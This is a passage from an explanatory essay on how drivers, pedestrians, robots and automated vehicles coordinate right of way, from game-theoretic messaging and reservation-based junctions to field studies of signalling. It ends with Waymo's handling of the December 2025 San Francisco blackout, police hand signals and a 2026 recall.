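Checking claims also works if urgency leaves evidence. An ordinary agent gains 0.5 from each lie, so if inspectors check one claim in a hundred, the fine for a false claim has to exceed 50.

The third remedy is to keep a record of claims. Suppose each agent may claim urgency only once a month. Claiming it on an ordinary trip saves 0.5, while claiming it on an urgent one saves 5, so an agent on an ordinary trip should keep the claim if the chance of needing it later in the month is above 10%. This costs no money, but an agent with two emergencies in a month can't report the second.

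### What one bit can say

Pedestrians have an easier problem because they don't all want the same thing. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2021) let pedestrians who each privately prefer one side exchange messages before they move. They look for "communication-proof" equilibria, in which no further conversation after these messages could make one pedestrian better off without hurting the other.

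These equilibria all work in essentially the same way. Each pedestrian sends one bit by saying "left" or "right". If they agree, they pass on that side; otherwise a fallback rule decides, such as "always left" or a joint coin toss. They never bump into each other, but neither learns how strongly the other prefers one side.

Heller and Kuzmics give an example with four equally common types of pedestrian. Two types prefer the left and two prefer the right, and in each pair one type cares a great deal about the side while the other hardly cares. A pedestrian who cares a great deal gets 0.9 on the preferred side and 0.1 on the other, while one who hardly cares gets about 0.5 on either. Pedestrians who collide get 0.

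| What the pedestrians do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Each takes the preferred side without a word | 0.35 |
| Everyone always passes on the same side | 0.50 |
| Each names a side, with a fallback rule for disagreements | 0.60 |
| Each also says how much it matters, at the risk of a collision | about 0.63 |
| Each reveals everything honestly | 0.65 |

So one bit achieves two-thirds of what full honesty would add to a fixed rule. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because someone who slightly prefers the right would claim to care a great deal. The fourth arrangement discourages this by making strong claims risky. When two pedestrians both claim to care a great deal about opposite sides, they collide about a third of the time. That risk might be tolerable for pedestrians, but it would not be for drivers.

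At the crossing, both drivers want to go first and both know it. Telling each other which outcome they prefer would be useless, and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, is poor at conveying how strongly they prefer it. One-bit messages therefore help pedestrians a lot, but they hardly help urgent drivers unless lying is penalized.

Where preferences do differ, a very narrow channel is enough for agents to coordinate. Heller and Kuzmics mention the 1997 American auctions of regional radio licences, where firms used the last digits of their bids to show which regions they wanted, which helped them avoid bidding against each other.

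### Machines with a shared goal

Robots that belong to one owner have no reason to exaggerate, so a rule can replace messages between them if none has information the others lack. Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) studies agents that all want the same outcome and can coordinate either by following conventions a designer imposes or by learning. A rule can replace messages in Boutilier's model because every agent sees the complete state of the world, and the agents only have to choose the same plan from several that are equally good.

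A simple convention can replace communication if all the agents list the options in the same order. Goranko and colleagues point out that players who had agreed to choose the alphabetically first winning combination could win every game of this kind. The players have to agree before the game, but their agreement then covers situations nobody had foreseen.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such agreements in the 1990s as "social laws", which a designer builds into the agents in advance. A traffic law for warehouse robots, for example, has to forbid enough movements to prevent collisions but still let every robot reach its destination. The robots then don't need to negotiate on the way, though some will take detours that turn out to be unnecessary.

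Later research dropped the assumption that every agent sees everything, and assigned a penalty to each message. An agent should then send a message only if it improves the team's expected result by more than that penalty. In the urgency example, one agent's message is enough. Suppose A always waits unless it reports that it is urgent. If A is ordinary, the waiting penalty is 1, the lowest possible. If A is urgent, B waits instead, with an average penalty of 2.8. The overall average waiting penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 1.36, the same as if both agents had sent messages.

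A also needs to send a message in only one in five encounters. Each message reduces the waiting penalty from 10 to an average of 2.8, so it is worth sending if the penalty for sending it is less than 7.2. This works only because A gives B's waiting the same weight as its own, whereas a selfish A would always say that it was urgent.

Messages can also make planning easier. If agents can communicate freely, they can pool what they know and plan as if they were a single agent. Without communication, the designer must decide in advance what each agent should do after everything it might privately observe, and computing the best such plan is intractable in general.

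### Junctions that take reservations

Automated junctions combine rules and messages. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a computer at each junction that takes reservations from approaching cars. Each car sends its arrival time, speed, size and other details. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it. If no other car has reserved any tile on that path for the same moment, the computer confirms the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car must ask again. No car may enter without a reservation, so a lost message can delay a car but should not cause a crash.

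In the basic version, the first car to ask for the space gets it. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that this rule needs only minimal information. The messages give the computer each car's destination and arrival time, and the rule determines which car goes first.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations of a junction with three lanes in each direction, the reservation system delayed cars by at most 0.35 seconds on average. Delays were only slightly shorter in their "optimal" benchmark, in which cars ignored each other and drove straight through. In an earlier, simpler simulation, the system delayed the average car by less than a tenth of a second in more traffic than any of the traffic lights they tried could handle.

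Not all of this gain comes from communication. Dresner and Stone also simulated a stop sign that used the same radios and computer. Even in light traffic, it delayed cars by about three seconds more than the optimum because every car had to stop. Precise automated driving also lets cars pass through gaps too small for human drivers.

Cars can manage without the central computer when traffic is light. In VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone's *Replacing the Stop Sign* (2008), each car repeatedly broadcasts which path it will take and when. If two claims conflict, every car ranks them by the same list of rules:

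1. A car that has stopped at the junction goes before one that is still moving.
2. Between two moving cars, the one that will leave the junction earlier goes first.
3. Between two stopped cars, the one on the right goes first.
4. If neither is on the right, a car going straight on goes before one that is turning.
5. If that does not settle it, the car with the lower identification number goes first.

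With fewer than 0.2 cars per second, the simulated cars had almost no delay, compared with about 3 seconds at a four-way stop and 18 at a traffic light. The system could handle up to about 0.4 cars per second before queues built up.

Lost messages are more dangerous here than with a central computer, because a car that receives no competing claim proceeds as if the way is clear. But the cars repeat their claims so often that the simulations ran normally until 40% of messages went missing. With 40% to 60% of messages lost, five of 1,200 half-hour simulations had a collision, and at 70%, seven of 200 did.

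VanMiddlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that a car could gain by falsely reporting that it has stopped, and they suggest spot checks with penalties. A car has less to gain from misreporting its path, because it may be hit if it departs from the path it announced.

Emergency vehicles raise the same difficulty. In one version of Dresner and Stone's system, an ambulance marks its request as an emergency, and the computer then gives reservations only to cars in lanes with an emergency vehicle. This includes the cars in front of the ambulance, because it would otherwise be stuck behind them. In the simulations, ambulances had shorter delays than other traffic, especially when the roads were busy. Dresner and Stone recommend a secret key or something similar to prevent ordinary cars from marking their requests as emergencies.

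If cars reserve fixed times to cross an intersection, a late car causes trouble. *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (Qian, Gregoire and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by fixing only the order in which cars cross. Each automated car keeps far enough back to stop if a car with higher priority suddenly brakes, so a delay does not lead to a collision. Traffic lights direct human drivers, who can also follow an automated car through and so keep to the order of priority without knowing what it is.

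### When first-come does worse

Most early comparisons used junctions where all the roads were alike. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) constructed three cases in which first-come reservations do worse than traffic lights.

In one example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. In each six-second step, the junction can take six cars from the main road or two from the side road. Over two steps, twelve cars arrive on the main road and four on the side road. A traffic light that favours the main road lets all twelve through without delay, while the other four wait 12 seconds each, for a total delay of 48 seconds. First-come reservations mix the two streams, and the total delay is 96 seconds.

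Every agent can see which road is wider, so a "main road first" rule would remove the extra delay without any messages. First-come priority does badly because it uses arrival order, which is also visible, instead of road width.

In the second case, a group of six cars on a main road and two cars on a long side road are all due at a junction at the same time. The main-road cars have to pass another junction before they can book this one, so the side-road cars get their request in first, even though they won't arrive first. The six main-road cars then wait 6 seconds each, or 36 seconds in total. Well-timed lights would have held up only the two side-road cars, for a total of 12 seconds. A computer that plans using only the requests it already has cannot account for the six cars still to come.

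In the third case, drivers choose between a main road and a shorter side road that can carry 1,200 cars an hour. A long red light at the end of the side road keeps them off it. When reservations replace the light, all 1,800 drivers an hour choose the side road, and the queue grows by 600 cars every hour. The junction still looks almost empty because the queue forms upstream.

Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of Austin, Texas, using the city's own traffic data. The table gives the average travel time per car:

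| Network | Share of expected traffic | Ordinary controls | First-come reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main roads and their side streets | 100% | 26.4 min | 32.5 min |
| Motorway with slip roads | 70% | 5.4 min | 15.6 min |
| City centre | 100% | 15.5 min | 7.5 min |

Reservations did best in the city centre, where crossing roads tend to be similar and drivers can avoid a busy junction by taking a parallel street. On the motorway, most of the delay fell on cars trying to join, and Levin and colleagues are not sure why. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* therefore searches for the best mix of reservations and traffic lights across a city.

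Crossing in strict order of arrival also slows traffic, because the junction needs a longer gap between cars from different roads than between cars from the same road. Suppose cars on the same road can enter one second apart, and each switch between roads adds two seconds. If ten cars arrive alternately from two roads and cross in that order, the last enters 27 seconds after the first. If they cross in two groups of five, the last enters 11 seconds after the first. Miculescu and Karaman (2016), in *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals*, find that grouping cars is the key to keeping delays short in heavy traffic.

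Better information can also help. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) simulates three strategies that use increasing amounts of communication. In the first, cars see only each other's positions and speeds. They don't know who is going to turn, so they cross one at a time, and the junction becomes congested at 200 cars per lane per hour. In the second, the cars also share where they are going, so two can cross together if their paths allow it, and congestion starts at 400. In the third, cars over a wide area exchange data and compute a nearly optimal crossing order, which raises the figure to 600. However, the strategies differ in more than what the cars communicate, and ordinary turn signals could supply much of the information that the second one adds.

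The number of possible orders limits such planning. Ten cars can cross in about 3.6 million orders, including those that would require overtaking. *Pay for Intersection Priority* acknowledges that its method does not scale to large networks. The request-and-refuse procedure can also be a bottleneck, and *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* (Levin, 2017) proposes that the computer assign times to cars without waiting for requests.

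Designers are still trying to bring private facts into the decision. *LIDSA* (2026) criticises reservation systems for having no built-in way to reason about intentions or priorities. It proposes using these to assign right of way, with fixed rules to check that the assignment is safe. But earlier work on auctions, in which cars bid for their turn, suggests that much of the benefit can come from visible facts. Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, found that simple auctions often beat first-come priority because they partly randomised the order, which gave longer queues a larger share of the junction. A rule based on the number of cars in each queue might have achieved much of this without any information about how urgent each journey was.

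## Do people on the road go by rules, movement or signals?

Ordinary traffic has no computer assigning reservations, and people on the road seem to manage with very few messages. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver honked, and only two flashed their lights.

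### 701 encounters

The researchers chose six places where people often crossed without traffic lights, nearly all on roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Drivers had priority at five of them. The sixth was a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority.

On weekdays in November and December 2017, two observers stood near each site and picked the next pedestrian who was about to cross as a vehicle approached. One watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver. They dictated what they saw into a voice recorder, then entered it in an app that listed 99 kinds of event. The researchers later merged these into 20 kinds. Of the 989 recorded cases, the researchers dropped 288 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle had not interacted.

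The observers had data on drivers' hands in 475 of the encounters and saw a gesture in 19, or 4%. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, and 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

Drivers gave way far more often where pedestrians had priority. At the zebra crossing, 73% slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped, compared with 20% and 10% at the other five sites combined. There was only one zebra crossing, so something else about the location may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers there did not slow because they couldn't tell whether the pedestrian meant to cross. But they also cite a study in the Czech city of Olomouc in which 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings even to pedestrians who were waiting, so pedestrians can't safely rely on the rule alone.

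The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. They read out two lists of cues. One covered the vehicle, such as its speed, distance and braking, and the other covered the driver, such as eye contact and hand gestures. In Leeds and Athens, people picked a larger share of the vehicle cues than of the driver cues, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. In Munich there was no clear difference, but only 14 people answered there. These answers are weaker evidence than the observations because people may not know what they reacted to.

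Signals may be important despite the low counts. If movement settled 95 of every 100 encounters and the other five would end in a standstill unless somebody waved, an observer would see a wave in only 5% of encounters, close to what Lee and colleagues found. The study did not single out such hard cases, and the observers avoided rush hour. They also gave up recording eye contact because they could not be sure when it happened. Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to be more common on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks.

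Later work supports what they say about distance. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer review fifteen papers from 2024 and 2025 and conclude that people rely on movement early in an encounter and use explicit signals more often as they get closer. One of the papers, by Pipkorn and colleagues, used recordings of drivers and pedestrians in the United States and found that moving road users exchanged cues in both directions least often at zebra crossings and stop signs. This suggests that people have less to communicate when there is a clear rule.

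### How braking becomes a message

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian slows the car and also lets the pedestrian see that it is slowing. Markkula and colleagues separate these two effects. In their framework, what road users do can concern movement or perception, and in either case they can do it, show it to others or ask others to do it:

| | Doing it | Showing it | Asking others to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
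| **Movement** | Driving across | Using a turn indicator | Waving someone through |
| **Perception** | Checking the side road | Displaying that the car has detected a pedestrian | Sounding a siren |

A seventh type covers thanks and complaints. One act can belong to several types. In this framework, a signal is implicit if it also affects the road user's own movement or perception, as braking does, and explicit if it doesn't. A signal doesn't have to be intentional, so a pedestrian who walks towards the kerb gives one even if they don't mean to.

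Speed is informative because a car needs room to stop, so the nearer it gets without slowing, the surer a pedestrian can be that it won't stop. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop. If the car is still at full speed 20 metres away, the driver would have to brake at almost 5 m/s². At 12 metres, it would take 8 m/s², which is close to what tyres can manage on a dry road.

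Braking early shows sooner that a driver means to stop. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from a pedestrian, and both mean to stop. One starts braking gently at once, while the other holds that speed and brakes at the last comfortable moment. For the first two seconds, the late braker looks just like a driver who won't stop, while the early braker slows to 38 km/h. Stopping this way takes two seconds longer, but the pedestrian can set off sooner, so the early braker may not have to stop at all. Slowing is also more convincing than a wave because it delays the driver.

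Drivers use sideways movement too. Lee and Domeyer describe a simulator study by Yang and colleagues in which drivers moved towards pedestrians when planning to yield and away from them when not.

Not every movement is easy to read. In another reviewed paper, Mohammad and colleagues made simulated cars brake very briefly to show what they intended. This did not change which gaps human drivers accepted when overtaking or how fast they responded, perhaps because the drivers could not perceive such slight braking in the simulator. Movement can also mislead. In *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings*, Nathanael and Papakostopoulos describe an automated car that edged forward at a four-way junction, as drivers do to claim their turn, and then paused. Other drivers took the pause to mean that it had given up its turn. A second car was already crossing when the automated car set off again,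 and both it and a car behind it had to brake hard.

### Where practice departs from the written rule

Movement and road layout can also override a rule that everyone knows. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos cite research by Björklund and Åberg (2005), who asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield in ten imaginary crossing situations. None of the roads was a major road, so the rule was always to yield to traffic from the right. The drivers' answers depended on the direction the other car came from, but also on the other driver's behaviour and the width of the roads.

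The drivers fell into four groups based on their questionnaire answers. One group said they rarely yielded, another that they always did, a third that they followed the rule most of the time, and a fourth that they varied from one junction to another. These are only self-reports, but they show why knowing the rule is not enough to coordinate drivers, since two who always yield will both wait and two who rarely yield may both go.

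Observations in Germany, which also has priority to the right, suggest similar informal rules. Lee and Domeyer report that Zhang and Theisen found road users more likely to give up their priority if they arrived later or were turning right, or if the other person was already close to the centre of the road. Cyclists disregarded the rule more often than drivers.

Signs and markings don't guarantee that drivers will yield either. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* reports preliminary results from 25 crossings in Swedish cities. Even where signs and markings required drivers to yield to cyclists, 30% did not, and fewer yielded where traffic was faster. A cyclist who relied on the sign alone would be 70% sure that a driver would yield, well below the 85% needed in the crossing game, where both sides have the same amount to lose.

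Some departures from the rule are less dangerous than they look. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos filmed a junction of two narrow one-way streets in Athens for about 16 hours. One street had a stop sign. They identified 153 cases in which someone on that street went ahead of a vehicle that had priority and was less than 25 metres from the junction. In 126 of these, a third road user had already affected the vehicle with priority, and the person at the stop sign took advantage of this. They did so in four ways:

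| What they did | Cases | Caused no extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed alongside someone who was already blocking the vehicle with priority ("covering") | 60 | 48 |
| Passed in front of a vehicle that had stopped for someone or something else ("ghost-covering") | 37 | 31 |
| Crept out behind a slow or turning vehicle, so that the next one had to yield ("sneaking") | 18 | 1 |
| Followed another vehicle closely across ("piggybacking") | 11 | 0 |

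When these drivers did delay someone, the delay was usually about two or three seconds.

The vehicles met about 1.5 times a minute, or nearly 1,500 times over the whole recording. Drivers broke the priority rule in roughly 10% of these encounters, but in only about 2% without the help of a third road user. A driver on the main street with a clear path could therefore rely on the stop sign. The informal rule mostly applied when the driver with priority could not have gone anyway, for example because of a queue beyond the junction. However, the junction mainly served local traffic, and a visitor might not know when breaking the priority rule was acceptable.

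Drivers with priority tolerate others going first only up to a point. When several vehicles used the same gap, the waiting driver typically edged forward as each new one arrived. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos interpret this as a complaint, though it also narrowed the gap for the next vehicle.

They also describe the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. It is technically illegal, but it lets the cars behind the turning car move on. It works only if the oncoming driver waits, so a driver from elsewhere who sets off promptly on green could hit a local who expected to go first.

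### The courtesy wave

Drivers who have priority sometimes stop and wave someone else through. Markkula and colleagues classify this mainly as a request for the other person to move and only secondarily as a sign that the driver will wait. The difference matters because the driver can promise only to wait, and the way may still not be clear.

Suppose A is waiting at a side road, and B, who has priority on a road with two lanes in the same direction, stops and waves A across. A can now be almost certain that B will wait, but another car may be coming in the second lane. Its driver expects A to obey the rule and may not see A behind B's car. If A accepts, A's payoff is 2 if the lane is clear and −10 if it isn't. If A declines and B drives on, A's payoff is 1. Accepting is better only if the chance of a hidden car is below one in twelve.

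The wave often achieves little even when it is safe. In the crossing game, B's wave gives A the better role but leaves the total payoff the same. Both may also lose time while A, who expected B to go, works out what B wants. A wave is more useful if A would otherwise wait a long time, or if B can't move because of a queue ahead.

The meaning of a driver's wave is not always clear. *Sharing social space with strangers*, an analysis of ten focus groups on driving etiquette, describes "giving the wave" as a way to acknowledge another driver. If one driver raises a hand to thank another for waiting, and the other takes it as an invitation to go, both may set off.

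### Lights and text on automated vehicles

A car without a driver cannot wave or make eye contact, so designers have proposed replacing these signals with lamps, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle. Most of the displays researchers have tested show that the car is yielding. Researchers disagree about whether such displays are needed. Lee and colleagues argue that there may be limited need for them on roads like those they observed, because people there already go by movement.

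The best evidence for displays is that they help people decide sooner. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues (2024), set in a space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. Pedestrians started crossing earliest when the automated vehicle had a changing display that showed it was yielding, and they trusted this vehicle most. But when the vehicle did not actually yield, 3 of the 31 people who saw this display crossed unsafely. Nobody did so with no display, or with a fixed display that showed only that the vehicle was automated. Three people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the result suggests that some pedestrians will believe a display over the vehicle's movement.

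Other trials found no benefit. Lee and colleagues cite work by Clamann and colleagues in which displays did not help people understand what an automated vehicle would do, apparently because people watched its speed and movement instead. A signal can also fail badly if people have not learned what it means. In an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, participants rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best way to express both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

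The effect of a display may also depend on who sees it and when. In an online survey using pictures, Brill and colleagues (2024) found that displays made pedestrians, but not cyclists, more willing to cross. Gwak and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test drivers who met automated trucks merging onto a motorway. When a display identifying the trucks as automated came on at the start of the merging lane, the trucks were harder to avoid and drivers changed lanes more abruptly. The trucks were easier to avoid when the display came on 300 metres earlier.

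Displays may also replace cues from a driver whom many people never look for. In a 2025 experiment by Berge and colleagues, cyclists met a car whose driver was hidden. Only 30% noticed that nobody seemed to be at the wheel, but 98% did when the experimenters prompted them.

Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, most recently from 2025, does not settle whether vehicles need displays. It recommends that any display match the vehicle's motion, use no more than about three messages and give no advice to other road users. A car could show that it is stopping, but it should not show "walk". That message would have the main problem of the courtesy wave, because the car's computer controls only its own car and cannot detect every other vehicle on the road.

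### Turn lamps and gaze in corridors

Robots make it possible to separate a signal from the movement that follows it. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, first tested how much people rely on each other's gaze. Two of the researchers walked towards people in a busy university corridor, sometimes looking the way they were going and sometimes the opposite way. There was a bump, a brush or a last-moment sidestep in 30% of 43 encounters when they looked where they were going, and in 49% of 73 when they looked the wrong way. The difference was only just statistically significant.

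They then had people walk towards a robot in a corridor less than two metres wide. The robot signalled at a distance of 4 metres and started to change lanes at 2.75 metres, when it was probably too late for the person to react to its movement. It always moved to its left, although people in North America usually pass on the right. Anyone who followed that habit would end up in the robot's way.

One version of the robot used blinking turn lamps, and all 11 people who met it came within a metre of it. Another version had a face on a screen that turned towards the side the robot was about to take, and 8 of the 16 people who met it came that close. So the gaze led about half of them to depart from the usual rule, while the lamps had no visible effect.

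Hart and colleagues call the gaze implicit, but it is explicit under Markkula and colleagues' definition, because turning the face changed neither where the robot went nor what its sensors detected. The experiment therefore compares a familiar explicit signal with an unfamiliar one. Earlier work fits this interpretation. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) reports that people in the same kind of corridor did not understand the lamps. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) let people watch the robot turn with its lamp blinking before they had to pass it. Hart and colleagues report that one such demonstration was enough for people to understand the signal.

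A robot can also show what it intends to do without lamps or a face. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly passed a slow robot that signalled only by how it moved. In different trials, its movement emphasised its destination, emphasised which side it would pass on, or just avoided collisions. People walked more smoothly when it emphasised the passing side. Emphasising the destination did not help, since people could already see that the robot was going to the other end of the corridor.

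In one version, the robot chose its side at random and kept to it. In two others, it adapted to the side the person seemed to be taking. People walked about equally smoothly with all three but rated the adaptive robots as more competent, so the competence ratings may reflect how well the robot got out of the way as much as how clearly it signalled. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, people rated all the versions similarly, even though they had walked differently around them. In a second experiment with 45 people, signalling by movement still helped people walk smoothly when they were distracted.

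## What happens when driverless cars meet a missing signal or an overriding one?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city. Its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. The outage therefore tested a fallback rule, a priority rule that applies when the usual signal is missing.

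The rule worked most of the time. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But Fortune describes videos of some cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and others stopping in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. One resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment.

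### Why the cars stopped

The cars could apply the four-way stop rule by themselves, but Waymo had added a check. In some cases, a car sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for a reply. Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, gave a timeline of what followed.

Some lights were already dark at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

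This timing suggests that the message channel failed, rather than the rule, since the cars used the same rule at 1 p.m. as at 5:30. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more lights may have been dark and the streets busier by the evening, and because the account is the company's own.

Even a small excess of requests causes long delays if it continues. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They can keep up if 9 arrive each minute at an even pace, but if 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 60 others ahead of it and waits six minutes. Cars normally request help at different times because their problems are unrelated, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

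Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if all of them had happened at dark lights, the cars would have made fewer than one such stop for every four dark lights they got past.

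The filing also concedes that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Some cars may have been waiting for permission to do what they would have done correctly without it.

### When is it worth asking?

The crossing game gives a rough estimate of what an employee's answer is worth. Suppose a car assigns probability *p* to the other car waiting, and *p* is above the reliance threshold, so the first car should go if it has no help. Its average payoff from going is 12*p* − 10. If an employee could say for certain what the other car would do, the first car would get 2 when the other waits and 1 when it goes, or 1 + *p* on average. The employee's answer is therefore worth the difference, 11(1 − *p*), minus the loss from the delay.

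At 90% confidence, the answer is worth 1.1, slightly more than the 1 that a driver loses by letting another car go first. At 98%, it is worth only 0.22, so the car should ask if a reply takes a few seconds, but not if it takes several minutes. Waymo's cars kept waiting for answers even after the delay outweighed the value of many of them.

The game also leaves out everyone else at the junction. Other drivers can't see that a car is waiting for a message, so they have to guess whether it is about to go. Casimiro and colleagues treated waiting as the safe response to a lost reply, but a car waiting on a crowded street blocks the traffic behind it, which may include a fire engine. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move its cars themselves.

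### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Since the blackout, a sudden rise in requests about dark lights triggers an internal alert so that managers can act sooner. The company can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

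The calculation above supports the second change. One dark light is ambiguous, since the car's sensors might have missed a working lamp. If the whole district has no power, there is much less doubt, so *p* is already high when the car arrives. A single message about the district can also replace many messages about individual lights.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, according to Waymo's timeline. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. The Teamsters union in California, which opposes driverless trucks,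 called the technology premature.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had published one. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the staff's recommendations, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. In its later account, Waymo said the staff did answer, but late, which rules out a complete loss of contact. Waymo didn't explain there how it decided which requests to answer first.

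That order matters because, as Smith noticed, some robotaxis were blocking others. An employee telling a car to proceed doesn't help if another stationary Waymo is in front of it. The staff would have to free the cars in the right sequence, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The result resembles the deadlock of four cars that each yield to the right, except that one company controlled many of these cars and could have ended the deadlock from outside.

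Smith also questions how the industry should classify such cars. On the industry's automation scale, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

Waymo's changes don't fully provide the planning for lost communications that he called for, because the message marking a region as blacked out also has to reach the cars. The four-way stop rule needs no connection, so a car could fall back on it if no reply came within, say, ten seconds, but it would then sometimes cross while unsure.

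Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address. Another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), has since given cities more control. Sierra Daily News reports that new DMV regulations let local emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, which cars already inside must leave. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) also describes this power. Such a zone could keep cars out of a blacked-out district, but a car stuck at a blocked junction could not obey the order to leave.

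### An officer in the road

During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. An officer can override a rule that is still in force, for instance by holding back cars that have a green light. Digital Trends describes an early demonstration in which a Waymo car recognised and obeyed an officer's signals at a junction with a dead light. Waymo had begun teaching its cars to read gestures in 2016, starting with cyclists' hand signals.

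Police officers have found the cars less reliable since then. A deputy chief of the San Francisco police says in a Police Executive Research Forum publication that the cars have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". Cars have stopped for his motorcycle officers at a junction and then driven on. Officers also can't speak to the car from outside. Police1 reports that a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove through a junction blocked by police cruisers, past officers holding a suspect at gunpoint. The officers directed it out, and nobody was hurt.

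In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The recall was a software update, so the cars could stay in service. Waymo had finished updating them on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

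A driver who has seen a stop sign knows it still applies when a lorry hides it, but a driver who loses sight of a hand signal has to judge whether the last instruction still applies. Suppose an officer lets two roads go in turn, switching at random moments, on average every 30 seconds, and a car that the officer has stopped loses sight of the officer. The chance that the car's road now has permission to go is 9% after 3 seconds and 43% after 30. It never rises above 50%, because after a long wait either road is equally likely to have the turn. That is far below the reliance threshold, so the car should stay where it is until it sees the officer again or sees the cross traffic stop.

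A real officer is more regular than this, but the car would still have to know when the last change happened. Either way, losing sight of the officer gives the car no information about what the officer now wants, whereas seeing the officer lower an arm is evidence that the instruction has changed.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that the person waving might not be a police officer, and that an officer might send the car towards a road it isn't allowed to use. A reader of the blog 4brad raised the first problem in 2019, asking how a car could verify a traffic officer. The reply was that an impostor would fool people as well. If only the car fell for it, the drivers behind would honk, which might prompt Waymo's staff to step in. This would help only if the staff had time to respond.

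### The traffic break

California's highway patrol has another way to override the rules, called a traffic break. A patrol car with its lights flashing weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to keep traffic behind it while crews remove debris or clear an accident. The weaving signals drivers to stay back, as the lights do, but it also physically blocks them.

Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but when he first encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the police during a traffic break. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back.

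For Hogan, the episode shows that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. That is true, but the car may have needed less social understanding than this suggests. A simple rule, "Never pass a police car that is weaving with its lights on," would have covered the case. The harder problem is that designers have to think of such a rule beforehand, while Hogan could work out what to do on the spot.

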